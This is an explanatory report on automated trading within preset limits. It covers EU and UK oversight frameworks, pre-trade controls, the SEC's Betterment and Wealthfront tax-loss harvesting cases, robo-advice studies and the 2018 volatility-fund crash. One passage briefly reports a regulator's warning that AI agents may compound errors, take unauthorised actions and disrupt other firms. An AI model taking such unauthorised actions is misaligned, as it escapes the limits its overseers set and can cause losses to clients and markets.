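# Automated trading within preset limits: AI in portfolio rebalancing, dynamic hedging and high-frequency trading

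## Advice, limited execution and the three trading tasks

In automated trading, computer programs send orders to a financial market, often without anyone approving each order. People decide in advance what the program should aim for, what it may trade and how large or fast its trading may become, and the program trades on its own within those limits. Savings apps use automated trading to keep customers' portfolios in a chosen mix, banks use it to offset the risks of products they have sold, and brokers use it to send large orders to the market piece by piece. Much of this software follows fixed rules that a programmer wrote. Some of it relies on trained models, whose behaviour comes from data. In 2026, some retail brokers began to allow AI agents, which are language models that plan steps and use tools, in this case a brokerage account.

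In advisory use, a program recommends a trade and a person decides whether to place it. In a limited automated decision (limited execution), the program places trades within limits that people set beforehand, without approval of each one. Both can use the same calculation, but people are involved at different points, which changes the mistakes they can catch before money is lost.

Under MiFID II, the EU's main statute on securities markets, trading counts as algorithmic if a computer algorithm determines any individual parameter of an order, unless it only routes the order to a venue or processes it after the trade. This holds even if a human intervenes, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow. A trader who presses "send" on an order whose size a program calculated is therefore legally trading algorithmically, even though the program only gave advice. National supervisors had applied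 the rules differently, and in February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority issued them a briefing that covers, among other things, the meaning of key terms.

### One order, from data to market

The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB) is a private-sector body in which banks, investors and other market participants agree on standards of conduct. Its *AI in Trading* (2026) illustrates the path of an order with a worked example of a firm that continuously quotes prices at which it will buy and sell currencies.

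The path starts with data: market prices, the firm's own positions, news, central bank documents and analysts' reports. A language model turns the text into a signal, such as a score for market mood. Language models are slow for this business, so the firm keeps them several steps away from any client or trading venue. Other models combine the signals into forecasts of prices and client demand, compare the firm's positions with the risk it is willing to carry, and estimate market impact, the price change that a trade itself causes. Pricing and execution programs then decide how, where and when to trade. In FMSB's example, these programs use reinforcement learning, meaning developers trained them by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. If the result is, for example, an order to sell five million euros for dollars, automatic pre-trade controls check its size, its price and the position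 it would create before it leaves the firm. If the order passes, it goes to market, and the completed trade becomes new data.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) divides AI agents into nearly the same layers: data perception, reasoning, strategy generation, and execution with control.

Under advice, a person must approve each decision before it goes to the pre-trade control. The sale of five million euros appears on a screen, and nothing happens until a trader accepts it. Under limited execution, no one approves each trade. Instead, someone sets the limits beforehand and writes the mandate (the instruction that tells the system what to aim for and what it may trade). Someone also watches the results and can pull the kill switch, which cancels the system's open orders and stops it from sending more. Under full discretion, the program would also choose its own strategy and monitor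 its own performance, leaving people with little control except the kill switch. FMSB reports no system of that kind in wholesale markets, where institutions trade with one another.

FMSB also sorts the uses of AI by where the AI sits on this path. Support tools, such as a program that reads a client's chat message and fills in a trade ticket, typically do not interact with the market. Input modules supply forecasts or liquidity measures to a larger system that trades by conventional rules. Practitioners named this as the most common use. In what FMSB calls system logic, AI performs part of the trading itself, such as choosing the venue for an order or splitting a large order into small ones.

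FMSB describes input modules as one step removed from execution, but that step is in software. If conventional code acts on an AI forecast without human approval, a bad forecast still becomes a bad order. The category indicates how much of the system is AI, but not how much of it runs without approval.

### The autonomy scale in the Mills Review

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), offers a finer scale of the human role, with five levels named after what the human does. An operator uses AI on demand, for example to summarise the terms of an account. A collaborator compares savings products together with the AI. A consultant states preferences while the AI builds a plan for switching accounts. An approver signs off a transfer that the AI has prepared. An observer monitors the AI as it acts continuously within preset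 limits.

Mills took the scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay by Feng and colleagues that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in July 2025. The essay treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so developers can build a very capable agent that does nothing without its user. Feng and colleagues also propose "autonomy certificates", in which a governing body would state the highest level at which an agent may operate.

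The two versions differ at the top levels, where limited execution belongs. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's summary, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, the agent acts without contacting the essay's approver unless it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, such as a missing password, or needs a signature for something consequential. The essay's observer can watch the agent and switch it off, but cannot otherwise change its course. Mills's observer has considerably more control, having set the agent's boundaries. So a program that trades freely up to £5,000 and asks for approval above that sum is at level four in the essay, while on Mills's description its small trades look like level five.

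The scale also doesn't measure the stakes. A program that may move £50 a month between two funds and one that runs a bank's currency positions can both have a human observer. The level is still useful for asking who is accountable for what. On Burges Salmon's reading of the review, the UK rules that make senior managers personally accountable come under strain at level four, where effective oversight gets difficult, and by level five firms will struggle to produce any evidence of human control.

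### Three tasks

Rebalancing returns a portfolio to its target weights, the intended share of each asset, once an asset has drifted outside a tolerance band. For example, if a saver has chosen 60% shares and 40% bonds, and a good year raises the shares to 66%, the app sells some shares and buys bonds. *Regulatory Considerations Regarding Accelerated Use of AI in Securities Markets* (Lim, Singh and Stobo, 2025), a technical note for the International Monetary Fund, traces how robo-advisers, online services that build and run portfolios with little human contact, took over rebalancing. Early ones proposed a product after a questionnaire. Later ones proposed adjustments according to predefined rules, and the most advanced invest fully automatically with self-learning algorithms. Some companies have thus advised on rebalancing while others, sometimes of the same kind, have carried it out.

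Dynamic hedging means repeatedly adjusting one position to offset the changing risk of another. For example, a bank might sell savers a product that returns their money after five years plus a share of any rise in the stock market. The higher the market goes, the more the bank will owe, so it holds some shares to offset that risk, buying more as prices rise and selling some as they fall. A program can recalculate the right holding all day, whereas a person would find the work tedious and do it late.

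Fast execution on prescribed data is the narrowest of the three tasks. Someone else has already decided what to trade, or at least by what rule, and the program acts on data feeds that its designers chose. For example, if a pension fund tried to buy half a million shares of one company all at once, the price would jump, so an execution algorithm splits the order into small ones and spreads them over the day in proportion to the usual trading volume. High-frequency trading, in which programs open and close positions within seconds or less, also belongs in this category, although the firm trades for its own profit and the program chooses when to buy and sell.

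The tasks put different pressure on a market. Ordinary rebalancing to fixed weights sells what has risen and buys what has fallen. The bank in the hedging example instead buys as prices rise and sells as they fall. An execution algorithm has no built-in direction, because the order specifies whether to buy or sell.

### What people can limit

Each kind of limit in the table below stops one sort of mistake. The figures are only illustrations.

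| Limit on | Example of a rule | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Only shares of the 500 largest US companies | The program buys the wrong ones, or all in one industry |
| Order size | No order above £10,000 | Many small orders add up |
| Price | No purchase more than 2% above the last trade | The price climbs in small steps and the ceiling climbs with it |
| Rate | At most five orders a second | Wrong orders go out steadily for hours |
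| Position | Never more than £1 million in one asset | The program buys and sells the same shares over and over and pays costs each time |
| Loss | Stop after losing £50,000 in a day | The stop comes after the loss, and may leave a hedge half finished |
| Time | Trade only in the first hour, or only this month | Anything within the permitted time |

Limits work better together. With only the size and rate rules, a faulty program could buy £3 million of shares in a minute. The position rule would stop it buying any one stock after twenty seconds. EU and US rules require firms to check orders against limits like these before the orders reach the market. Much also depends on whether an order that breaks a limit triggers a hard block, which stops it, or a soft alert, which someone can override.

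Even a full set of limits only caps the size of a mistake. It doesn't test whether a trade is a good idea, so a program can follow a foolish mandate for months without reaching any of them. People also set limits for the conditions they expect, so a price limit that suits a quiet day may block every necessary hedge on a volatile one. Loosening it enough for volatile days leaves little protection on quiet days. A firm's own limits also don't account for what other firms are doing. Exchanges partly address this with circuit breakers, which pause trading after a large price move.

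FMSB bases its main argument on these controls. They sit outside the AI and every order has to pass them, so they cap the exposure a model can build up, however opaque it is. Banks also have model risk management, their procedures for testing, approving and monitoring models. FMSB concludes that together these arrangements already manage many of the risks of AI in trading, and it sees no clear need at present for separate AI rules. It says firms should put more effort into monitoring what complex models produce than into explaining how they produce it.

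This argument seems right about the size of one firm's loss, since a £1 million position limit holds whether a fixed rule, a trained model or a language model produced the order. It is weaker for harms that no limit measures, such as a pattern of orders that misleads other traders even though each order is small and reasonably priced. FMSB accepts this and asks for additional controls to detect such patterns where learning programs make markets. It also accepts that the argument would fail if firms put AI into the control layer itself. The review draws on discussions with FMSB's own members, many of whom run these systems, and its cases are constructed scenarios, not records of incidents. It is a good guide to how firms arrange their controls, but evidence from actual failures is needed to judge whether those controls hold under stress.

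### Why placing the trade could change the risk

In advisory use, a misplaced decimal point might produce a recommendation to buy 40,000 shares of a small brewery, but a person has a chance to notice the mistake before any order is placed. In limited execution, the same mistake produces an order that goes through if it fits the limits, and more such orders can follow. *An eye on AI in financial services*, from Burges Salmon, describes a 2026 global survey of AI in finance, which warned that with more automated decisions "errors become harder to detect". According to The Standard's *SFC to offer additional guidance on agentic AI adoption*, Julia Leung, who heads Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission, has said that AI agents can compound errors over several steps, take unauthorised actions and disrupt other firms.

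Automated execution can move prices more suddenly than advice does. Customers who get the same recommendation act on different days or ignore it, while a program that runs a hundred thousand accounts can trade for all of them in the same minute. Advice can also cause crowding if enough people follow the same tip, but the market has longer to absorb their orders. When a program's trades move the price, the new price becomes part of the data for the next round of decisions. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that AI "could amplify volatility" in markets under stress, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a related point from members of its advisory group on AI, that speed, autonomy and shared suppliers can combine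 to make firms fail together even when their models differ.

Automated execution also shifts responsibility. The adviser and the customer both contribute to the decision when the customer accepts a bad recommendation, but nobody chooses the individual trade when a program makes a bad one within its limits. Attention then turns to whoever set those limits months earlier, perhaps with little idea of what the program would do with them. In retail finance, that person may be the customer. Mills therefore places the hardest questions of consent and redress at the observer level, where people set parameters and review outcomes afterwards. UK regulators said in a joint statement on 30 October 2026 that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the legal responsibility of the organisation that deploys it (summarised in The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services*, 2026). FMSB asks for two named people for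 every market-making AI agent, one who owns the code and one who answers for its use.

A serious argument against requiring human approval at every step is that people asked for it a hundred times a day tend to say yes automatically. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the dangers of the approver's role, and Mills warns that oversight weakens when reviewers have too much to do, lack the right information or trust the output too readily. Leung calls human review of every intermediate step unrealistic. Participants from banks and insurers expressed similar doubts in the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), where several preferred testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes. People trading manually also mistype, forget and react late. FMSB credits automation with reducing such errors but adds that model and technology risks have taken their place.

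This weakens the idea that a human click makes a trade safe. An approver who never refuses anything doesn't check quality but does limit speed, because a person can press a button only so many times an hour. If an error needs a click for each repetition, it grows slowly enough for somebody to question it. A firm that removes the click therefore has to replace it with a rate limit, a position limit and a working kill switch. Hong Kong's regulator is moving in roughly this direction. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports that the regulator wants controls in proportion to an application's authority and possible effect, and does not intend to require human approval of every action.

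### How much AI decides without approval

The newest broad figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the FCA and published on 26 October. Of its 196 respondents, 86% used AI. The detailed results cover only the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, and The Legal 500 cautions against applying them to the whole sector. Of these firms, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that humans then made and carried out, and only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected agents to take actions such as executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers, even counting planned deployments, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

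The 2% from 2026 is a share of firms and covers only agents, while the 2% in the previous survey, from 2024, is a share of AI use cases. The two figures therefore don't show whether anything has changed. In 2024 the Bank and the FCA asked 118 firms about their AI use cases. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that 55% of those use cases involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous.

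Hong Kong's regulator surveyed 20 large financial firms in July and August 2026. The Standard reports that 30% already used agentic AI in their operations and another 25% were piloting it. Some of that use was related to trading, with varying degrees of human involvement. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater are stricter, at least officially, and do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

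All of this concerns AI, mostly agents, but programs have routinely traded without approval of each order for decades. In the estimates Lim and colleagues give, algorithmic trading accounts for at least 30% of the value of share trading in every region they cover, with the highest percentage in the United States. Many of these programs follow fixed rules, while others use trained models to choose venues or split orders. FMSB says this use of models was in many cases already running at scale before the recent advances in AI. The banks' position is easiest to reconcile with this if "deciding trades" means choosing what to buy and sell, not how to execute an order someone has already chosen.

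The UK survey also bears on who can set sensible limits. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, and 81% of respondents relied on the supplier's assurances and contract terms for such systems. Only 24% said they understood these outside systems in depth, according to 凤凰网. A firm can cap the orders of a program it does not understand, but it will have trouble judging which caps the program is likely to reach.

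## Automatic rebalancing in managed retail accounts: the Betterment case

Betterment is a New York robo-adviser whose software trades automatically for clients, within limits set by the goal and portfolio they choose. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises investment advisers, penalised Betterment over one part of that service. *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023), the order that settled the case, describes an algorithm that used programmed rules and no trained model. The algorithm traded to save clients tax, but it used the same funds as rebalancing, and the two processes interfere with each other.

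### From target weights to trades

A robo-adviser proposes a portfolio based on a client's answers about goals, time horizon and tolerance for risk. The portfolio usually consists of exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold many securities and trade like a single share. The software then rebalances the account and looks for tax savings (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025, *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation*). The client sets the mandate by accepting the portfolio, though perhaps without much thought. *Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on a platform with a default of 50% shares, where even investors who had previously held only shares stayed at the default.

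Suppose an account holds $60,000 in a share fund and $40,000 in a bond fund. The target is 60% shares and 40% bonds, with a tolerance band of five percentage points, so the software trades only if shares fall below 55% of the account or rise above 65%. If shares gain 10% and bonds stay flat, shares make up $66,000 of $106,000, or 62.3%, and the software does nothing. If shares instead gain 25%, they make up $75,000 of $115,000, or 65.2%, which is outside the band. The software then sells $6,000 of the share fund and buys $6,000 of the bond fund, which brings shares back to $69,000, or 60% of the account.

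The width of the band determines how often the software trades. With a five-point band, shares have to gain almost 24% relative to bonds to trigger a trade, while with a one-point band a little over 4% is enough. Some designs trade only back to the edge of the band, which in this example would mean selling just $250 of shares.

Tax usually matters more than trading costs. If the client originally paid $60,000 for the share fund, a fifth of its present value is profit, so selling $6,000 creates a taxable gain of $1,200. At a tax rate of 15%, the client owes $180. At 0.02% of the value traded, the two trades together might cost $2.40. A well-designed program therefore tries to avoid selling. If the client deposits $10,000 that week, the software can put it all into bonds. The account then holds $75,000 in shares and $50,000 in bonds, a 60/40 split, and the client owes no tax. Trades of this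 size don't disturb the market, although trades by large funds that rebalance at a predictable hour can.

### Tax-loss harvesting and the wash-sale rule

Tax-loss harvesting means selling a fund that has fallen below its purchase price and buying a similar one, so that the client can set the loss against taxable gains. Suppose the client also paid $8,000 for a fund of foreign shares that is now worth $6,800. The software sells it and puts the money into another foreign-share fund. The client's mix of investments hardly changes, and the $1,200 loss cancels the $1,200 gain from rebalancing, saving $180 in tax. Much of that tax may only be postponed, because the new fund has a lower purchase price and a later sale will produce a larger gain.

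US tax law restricts the practice through the wash-sale rule. An investor can't use the loss after buying the same or a substantially identical security within 30 days before or after the sale, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's account of the SEC's robo-adviser cases. Rebalancing can trigger this rule. If foreign shares keep falling, the account may drift below its target for them two weeks later, and the program will have to buy more. If it buys the fund it sold, the client loses some or all of the deduction. To avoid this, the program has to track recent trades in all of a client's portfolios and buy the substitute instead.

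### What Betterment told clients and what its software did

Betterment introduced tax-loss harvesting in 2014 as an optional feature, and by January 2023 clients had turned it on in more than 275,000 accounts. Betterment advertised daily scans for losses and repeated that promise in the emails it sent clients after each harvest. A white paper on its website showed hypothetical results calculated from daily scans.

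The promise was generally true until January 2016. Betterment then ran into constraints related to the total volume of client trading, so it split clients into two groups and scanned them on alternate trading days. If a fund dipped on Tuesday and recovered by Wednesday, clients scanned on Wednesday might have no loss to harvest. The SEC found that Betterment did not analyse the effect on clients at the time or tell them about the change. Some of its materials still referred to daily scans until 2019, and it resumed daily scans in April of that year.

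Another problem affected clients who combined a Betterment portfolio with one designed by an outside manager, an option available from September 2017. If both portfolios used the same fund, a sale at a loss in one could become a wash sale when the other bought the fund. Betterment therefore blocked tax-loss harvesting in asset classes where the two portfolios ranked the same funds differently, but it didn't tell clients that combining portfolios could reduce their tax savings. About 5,600 accounts had combined portfolios and harvesting switched on.

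Two coding errors also turned harvesting off in accounts whose owners had turned it on. One, which began in April 2016, stopped two client databases from working together properly and affected at least 150 accounts. The other began in November 2015 and affected more than 600 joint trust accounts. Betterment learned of the joint trust error in June 2018, when a client asked about an account, and of the database error in January 2019, when an investment adviser asked about the low level of harvesting in its clients' accounts. It fixed each error soon afterwards, but it told no other clients about the joint trust error because it wrongly concluded that they had lost nothing. Its emails about the database error mentioned only 2018, although the error had lasted nearly three years.

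The table gives the SEC's estimates of the harm, with averages calculated from them.

| Cause | Clients or accounts that lost out | Lost tax benefits | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans every other day | About 25,000 | $1.9 million | $76 |
| Undisclosed block on overlapping funds | At least 3,200 | $1 million | About $310 |
| Two coding errors | At least 700 | $1.1 million | About $1,570 |

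The coding errors affected the fewest people but cost each of them about twenty times as much as the slower scans did. These losses could not have appeared on an account statement because they were tax savings that people never received.

Betterment settled without admitting or denying the findings. It accepted a censure and paid $9 million, more than twice the estimated harm, into a fund to compensate clients. The SEC also found that the company had changed its client contract without notice, including in July 2018, when it added a disclaimer of liability for missed harvests. For March 2016 to October 2017, Betterment couldn't produce accurate records of which clients had switched the service on.

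Max Schatzow, a compliance lawyer quoted in the trade publication RIABiz, called the case "really a disclosure case". That fits the legal charges but doesn't fully explain how clients lost money. Better disclosure would have let clients judge the slower scans or avoid combining portfolios, but it would not have helped the owner of a joint trust account, for whom the service did not run.

Pre-trade controls would not have helped either, because they check orders and these orders were never generated. Advice can fail in the same way, since a client may not notice a recommendation that never comes. But clients who handed over the trading were also promised they could stop watching their accounts, so the fault can last longer.

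Wealthfront, a competitor of Betterment, told clients from October 2012 to May 2016 that it monitored all their accounts to avoid wash sales. The SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018) records that the software did not do this, and that rebalancing itself could trigger a wash sale. Wash sales occurred in at least 31% of the accounts in the tax-loss harvesting programme and made up about 2.3% of the losses harvested from 2014 to 2016. Wealthfront said they reduced the average client's annual harvesting yield from 5.8% to 5.67%, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC charges Wealthfront and second robo-adviser for false disclosures*. It paid a $250,000 penalty, which also covered improper advertising and payments to bloggers for referrals. A limit on order size or price would not have stopped these purchases, because the only problem with them was that they came too close to an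 earlier sale.

### Comparing approval with automatic rebalancing

Clients can also lose money by ignoring good recommendations. The clearest evidence comes from *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* (Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2026), which reports a ten-week investment experiment run in 2022. The researchers assigned 1,000 people in the UK to three groups, and 742 of them took part in the investment stage. Each started with £50 of experimental money, and the researchers paid 100 randomly chosen participants the final value of their portfolios. One group invested alone. Another received a weekly recommendation from a formula fitted to each person's risk appetite. In the third group, the software carried out the recommendation unless the person overrode it.

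| Outcome | No software | Recommendation only | Automatic, with override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chances to rebalance that people or software used to improve the portfolio | 19% | 40% | 90% |
| People holding only the cash-like asset in the last week | 39% | 25% | 0.4% |
| Money in an asset that a mix of the others always beat | 14% | 6% | 5% |
| Average loss compared with the best portfolio | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |

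The loss in the last row is a difference in certainty equivalents. A certainty equivalent is the sure sum that a person would value as highly as a risky portfolio, so the measure accounts for how much risk each person wanted. Recommendations alone reduced this loss by £4.63 and automatic execution reduced it by another £2.82, so more than half of the benefit came from the advice. With advice alone, most people also avoided the inferior asset, whereas regular rebalancing improved greatly once the software did it.

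Members of the automatic group could still override the software, and in about a tenth of the weeks they did so and ended up with a worse portfolio. They strayed further from its plan after weeks in which every risky asset had lost money. One participant emailed the researchers to say that the inferior asset was clearly the most attractive, and that they would overrule the bot until its choices changed.

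The experiment favours automation in some ways. It was designed so that the recommended portfolio was the best one, so departing from it could only hurt. There were no taxes or trading costs. People in the other two groups also began with all their money in the cash-like asset, which lost 10% a week, and anyone who did nothing stayed there.

Bianchi and Brière (2024), in *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, studied real savings under a service that had to ask first. A large French asset manager added a robo-adviser to its employee savings plans in August 2017. The robot proposed a portfolio and sent an email whenever the account drifted too far from it, but the employee had to approve any rebalancing. The alert worked much like the tolerance band above. For each type of fund, the program compared the current weight with the target weight and sent an alert if

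|current weight − target weight| > threshold

for at least one type. It applied a similar test to a measure of overall portfolio risk.

Bianchi and Brière followed about 14,600 employees who had joined by November 2018, using monthly records from January 2016 to June 2021. The main comparison group was a sample of employees who had started to sign up and then declined. Those who joined raised the share of their money in stocks by about 3 percentage points, from an average of 22%. They also made 0.09 more allocation changes a month, against an average of 0.05. Their annual returns after fees rose by about 2.6 percentage points relative to the comparison group. To isolate the effect of rebalancing, Bianchi and Brière then limited the comparison to decliners whose portfolios were already close to the robot's proposal. The gain relative to this group was 1.2 percentage points.

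Employees rebalanced after 44% of alerts. The figure dropped to 22.5% during the falling markets of late 2018 and early 2020, when following the plan would have meant buying shares that had recently lost value. Keeping control cost employees little on average. Bianchi and Brière calculate that cumulative returns by June 2021 would have been 12.85% instead of 12.61% if the robot had carried out every recommendation immediately. They put the annual cost at 0.054 percentage points in their detailed analysis and 0.025 in their introduction. But the 1% of investors who lost most by keeping control gave up at least about 4 percentage points a year, while some others gained by ignoring the robot.

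The two studies' results probably differ because the portfolios drifted at different speeds. In the experiment, a risky asset could nearly triple or lose 90% in a week, so one missed rebalancing was expensive. The French savers held mostly safer funds and could answer an email late without much harm. If that is right, requiring approval does the least harm in slow savings accounts and the most in tasks such as hedging, where the right position keeps changing.

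The French result also has limits. It compares real investors with a simulation of automatic trading, not with people who had chosen such a service. Those who joined were a small, interested minority. Rebalancing in the plans carried no transaction fees, so the simulation is of little use for judging accounts where each trade costs money or creates a tax bill. Brière works for Amundi, whose record-keeping business supplied the data, although both researchers report no material interest in the results.

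Control may also affect who signs up. *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms* (Gaudeul and Giannetti, 2023) reports an experiment in which investors were more likely to adopt a trading algorithm if they could override it. A service that asks for approval might therefore earn slightly less for each client and still help more people. Studies of fully automatic services cannot show whether it does. In *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*, Rossi and Utkus studied people who moved from managing their own money to a large US robo-adviser. These clients received better portfolios and automatic execution at the same time, so the separate effect of execution is hard to identify.

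None of this research measures what happens when the software is wrong. The experiment used a formula that was correct by design, and the French simulation assumed that every recommendation would go through as intended. A fault that affects one account in a thousand would rarely turn up in a group of 250 people. The SEC's cases document such faults, but they come from companies that got into trouble, so they can't show how common the faults are. The usefulness of automatic execution also depends on the quality of the recommendation, and *AI Financial Advice* (2026) found that language models asked for portfolio advice mostly leave drift uncorrected.

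### Checking the code as well as the trades

A US investment adviser has a fiduciary duty to its clients, which means it must act with care and loyalty in their interest. The SEC didn't have to prove that Betterment or Wealthfront intended to mislead anyone, because negligence is enough under the main provision it applied.

Somebody has to compare what the company tells clients with what its code does. Betterment adopted an Algorithm Governance Policy in July 2017 that required its chief compliance officer, or a deputy, to judge whether software changes called for new disclosures. Even so, wrong statements about daily scanning remained uncorrected for almost two more years. The SEC partly blamed a lack of procedures for ensuring that compliance staff and engineers talked to each other. In 2021 Betterment introduced a yearly review of disclosures by both groups and gave engineers guidance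 on when to consult the lawyers.

Changes to the code also need testing before clients depend on them. SEC examiners have recommended access controls, audit logs, version control and a formal approval process for changes to robo-advisers' algorithms, according to the consultancy Waystone's *The SEC's Division of Examinations Published Observations From Their Series of Examinations*. These measures mostly guard against unauthorised changes. Betterment's move to alternate-day scanning was deliberate, so it needed a different safeguard. Running the old and new versions on the same accounts and comparing the harvests would have let the company estimate the cost before it made the change.

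Sampling accounts afterwards can catch faults that such tests miss. If a fault affects 150 of 100,000 accounts, a random sample of 500 would miss it nearly half the time. Drawing some accounts from each unusual type, such as joint trusts, gives a much better chance of finding it. Comparing counts would be better still. If 100,000 clients have turned harvesting on and the software scans only 99,850 accounts, an engineer can see on the first day that something is wrong. Betterment would have struggled to make that comparison before October 2017 because it lacked accurate records of its clients' choices.

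A rebalancing program can run without errors and still follow a bad target. In March 2026 the robo-adviser Ally Invest agreed to pay $500,000 over its "Cash-Enhanced" accounts, ThinkAdvisor reported. The accounts had no advisory fee but kept 30% of clients' money in cash at an affiliated bank, and part of the interest the bank earned ended up with an affiliated broker, according to the law firm Bressler (2026). A program that held cash at exactly 30% would have passed every technical test, so reviewers also need to ask who benefits from the target weights.

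### US rules in 2025 and 2026

Neither year appears to have brought a new federal rule on how robo-advisers must test or disclose their algorithms. In June 2025, the SEC withdrew several proposals at once, including one on "predictive data analytics" that would have addressed conflicts of interest in advisers' use of AI and similar technology. *Investment Adviser Compliance* (2026) also notes the withdrawal. Mondaq's *Risk #3* predicts that examiners will now rely on the existing duty of care and ask whether an adviser understood, tested and supervised its tools.

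Automated investment tools and trading algorithms remain among SEC examiners' priorities for fiscal 2026, including whether a firm's controls match its disclosures, according to the law firm Dorsey (2025). The SEC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Examination Priorities* (2026) carries a disclaimer that it has no legal force and creates no new obligations. *SEC Director Encourages AI Innovation And Industry Dialogue* (Tunstall, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Brian Daly, who directs the SEC's investment management division, invited firms to suggest how securities law should treat AI but previewed no new rules. By October the division was telling advisers not to wait for guidance, which might come "too late", according to *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance* (Jarvis, 2026).

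Some existing requirements may become lighter. The Labor Department, which oversees workplace retirement plans, began in March 2026 to vacate guidance that discusses financial institutions' use of computer models, according to ThinkAdvisor. The SEC's 2026 agenda classes every item from its investment management division as deregulatory. One of these items, according to National Law Review's *The SEC's New Rulemaking Agenda*, is a plan to revise Rule 204-2, which covers advisers' records. Betterment broke that rule when it failed to keep accurate records of which clients had turned harvesting on. The planned revision concerns the rule's scope and the burden of keeping electronic communications. If it also loosened the duty to record clients' choices, firms would find it harder to notice accounts that their software had skipped.

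## Daily rebalancing of volatility funds on 5 February 2018

On 5 February 2018, funds that bet on the volatility of US shares had to rebalance in a market where they were among the largest traders, unlike Betterment, whose trades were far too small to move the market. One product lost 96% of its value in a day. A fixed formula, with no AI, set the size of the funds' trades, and it worked as written.

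### A fixed multiple of each day's return

The VIX is an index of how much traders expect US share prices to swing over the next month. Cboe, a Chicago exchange, calculates it from the prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. The VIX tends to jump when shares fall. Traders can't buy the VIX itself, so they use VIX futures. The buyer of one contract gains $1,000 for every point the VIX ends up above the agreed price on a set date, and loses $1,000 for every point below it.

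Several funds promise a fixed multiple of the daily return on an index of VIX futures. If the futures rise 5% in a day, a fund with a multiple of 2 gains 10% and a fund with a multiple of −1 loses 5%. Funds with a negative multiple, called inverse funds, hold a short position, meaning they have sold futures and must later buy them back.

To keep its promise the next day, such a fund has to trade at the end of each day. Cheng and Madhavan (2009), in *The Dynamics of Leveraged and Inverse Exchange-Traded Funds*, derived the size of the trade. A fund with assets A and multiple L starts the day with futures worth LA, a negative number if it is short. If the futures return r, the position becomes LA(1 + r) and the assets become A(1 + Lr). For the next day the fund needs a position of L times its new assets, so it has to trade the difference:

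LA(1 + Lr) − LA(1 + r) = L(L − 1)rA

The table works this out for a fund that starts with $100 million on a day when futures rise 10%.

| $ million | L = 2 | L = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Position at the start | 200 | −100 |
| Position after the rise | 220 | −110 |
| Assets after the rise | 120 | 90 |
| Position needed for the next day | 240 | −90 |
| Trade at the close | Buy 20 | Buy 20 |

The inverse fund has lost money while its short position has grown, so the position is too large for its remaining assets and it has to buy some futures back. After a 10% fall, both funds sell $20 million of futures. Leveraged and inverse funds trade in the same direction because L(L − 1) is positive for every multiple above 1 or below 0. A fund of the same size with a multiple of −2 would trade three times as much as either fund.

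The formula also applies to an ordinary portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds, whose rebalancing works against the price move rather than adding to it as the leveraged fund's does. With L at 0.6 and bond prices flat, L(L − 1) is −0.24, so a $100 million portfolio sells $2.4 million of shares after they rise 10%.

Cheng and Madhavan also modelled the feedback. In simplified form, suppose the purchases that follow a 1% rise push the price up by a further k%. That further rise requires more purchases, so an initial rise of m ends up as m/(1 − k). The rise doubles if k is 0.5 and grows fivefold if k is 0.8. As k approaches 1, the model no longer has a stable price. The value of k increases with the funds' assets, with L(L − 1) and with the market impact of each order.

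### The afternoon of 5 February

Volatility had fallen to record lows in 2017, and the two main inverse products, XIV and SVXY, each gained more than 181% that year. Together they held $4.1 billion just before the crash, according to *Historic Vol Spike Rattles 2 Inverse VIX ETPs*. XIV was legally a debt of the bank Credit Suisse, which promised to pay holders according to the futures index and hedged that promise by shorting VIX futures. Credit Suisse warned in the prospectus that the notes' long-term expected value was zero.

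The most detailed account of the day is in *Set Capital LLC v. Credit Suisse Group AG* (2021), a Second Circuit appeals ruling in a lawsuit by investors. It recounts the facts as the investors alleged them, because US courts take a complaint as true at that stage of a case. By the stock market's close at 4 p.m., the S&P 500 had fallen 4.1%. The value of an XIV note, which a program calculated from futures prices, had dropped by a third, from $108.37 to $72.59. In the next 15 minutes Credit Suisse bought more than 105,000 VIX futures. The note was worth about $20 at 4:09 and just over $4 at 4:15.

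*The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018), from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, reports signs that other traders began bidding up futures at around 3:30 because they expected the funds to buy. In a single minute, at 4:08, 115,862 contracts changed hands, roughly a quarter of the entire market. By the end of the day the futures index had risen 96.1%, according to Invest In Vol's *VIX Spike and XIV Termination*.

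These figures fit the formula well. Nearly 15 million notes were outstanding, worth about $1.6 billion at the previous close, and hedging them at Friday's futures prices required a short position of about 107,000 contracts. At 4 p.m., with futures up by a third, Credit Suisse had to buy back about half of these contracts under the formula. After a rise of 96%, it had to buy back nearly all of them, or about 105,000. The bank therefore seems to have bought roughly what a neutral hedge required, an amount that doubled while it was buying.

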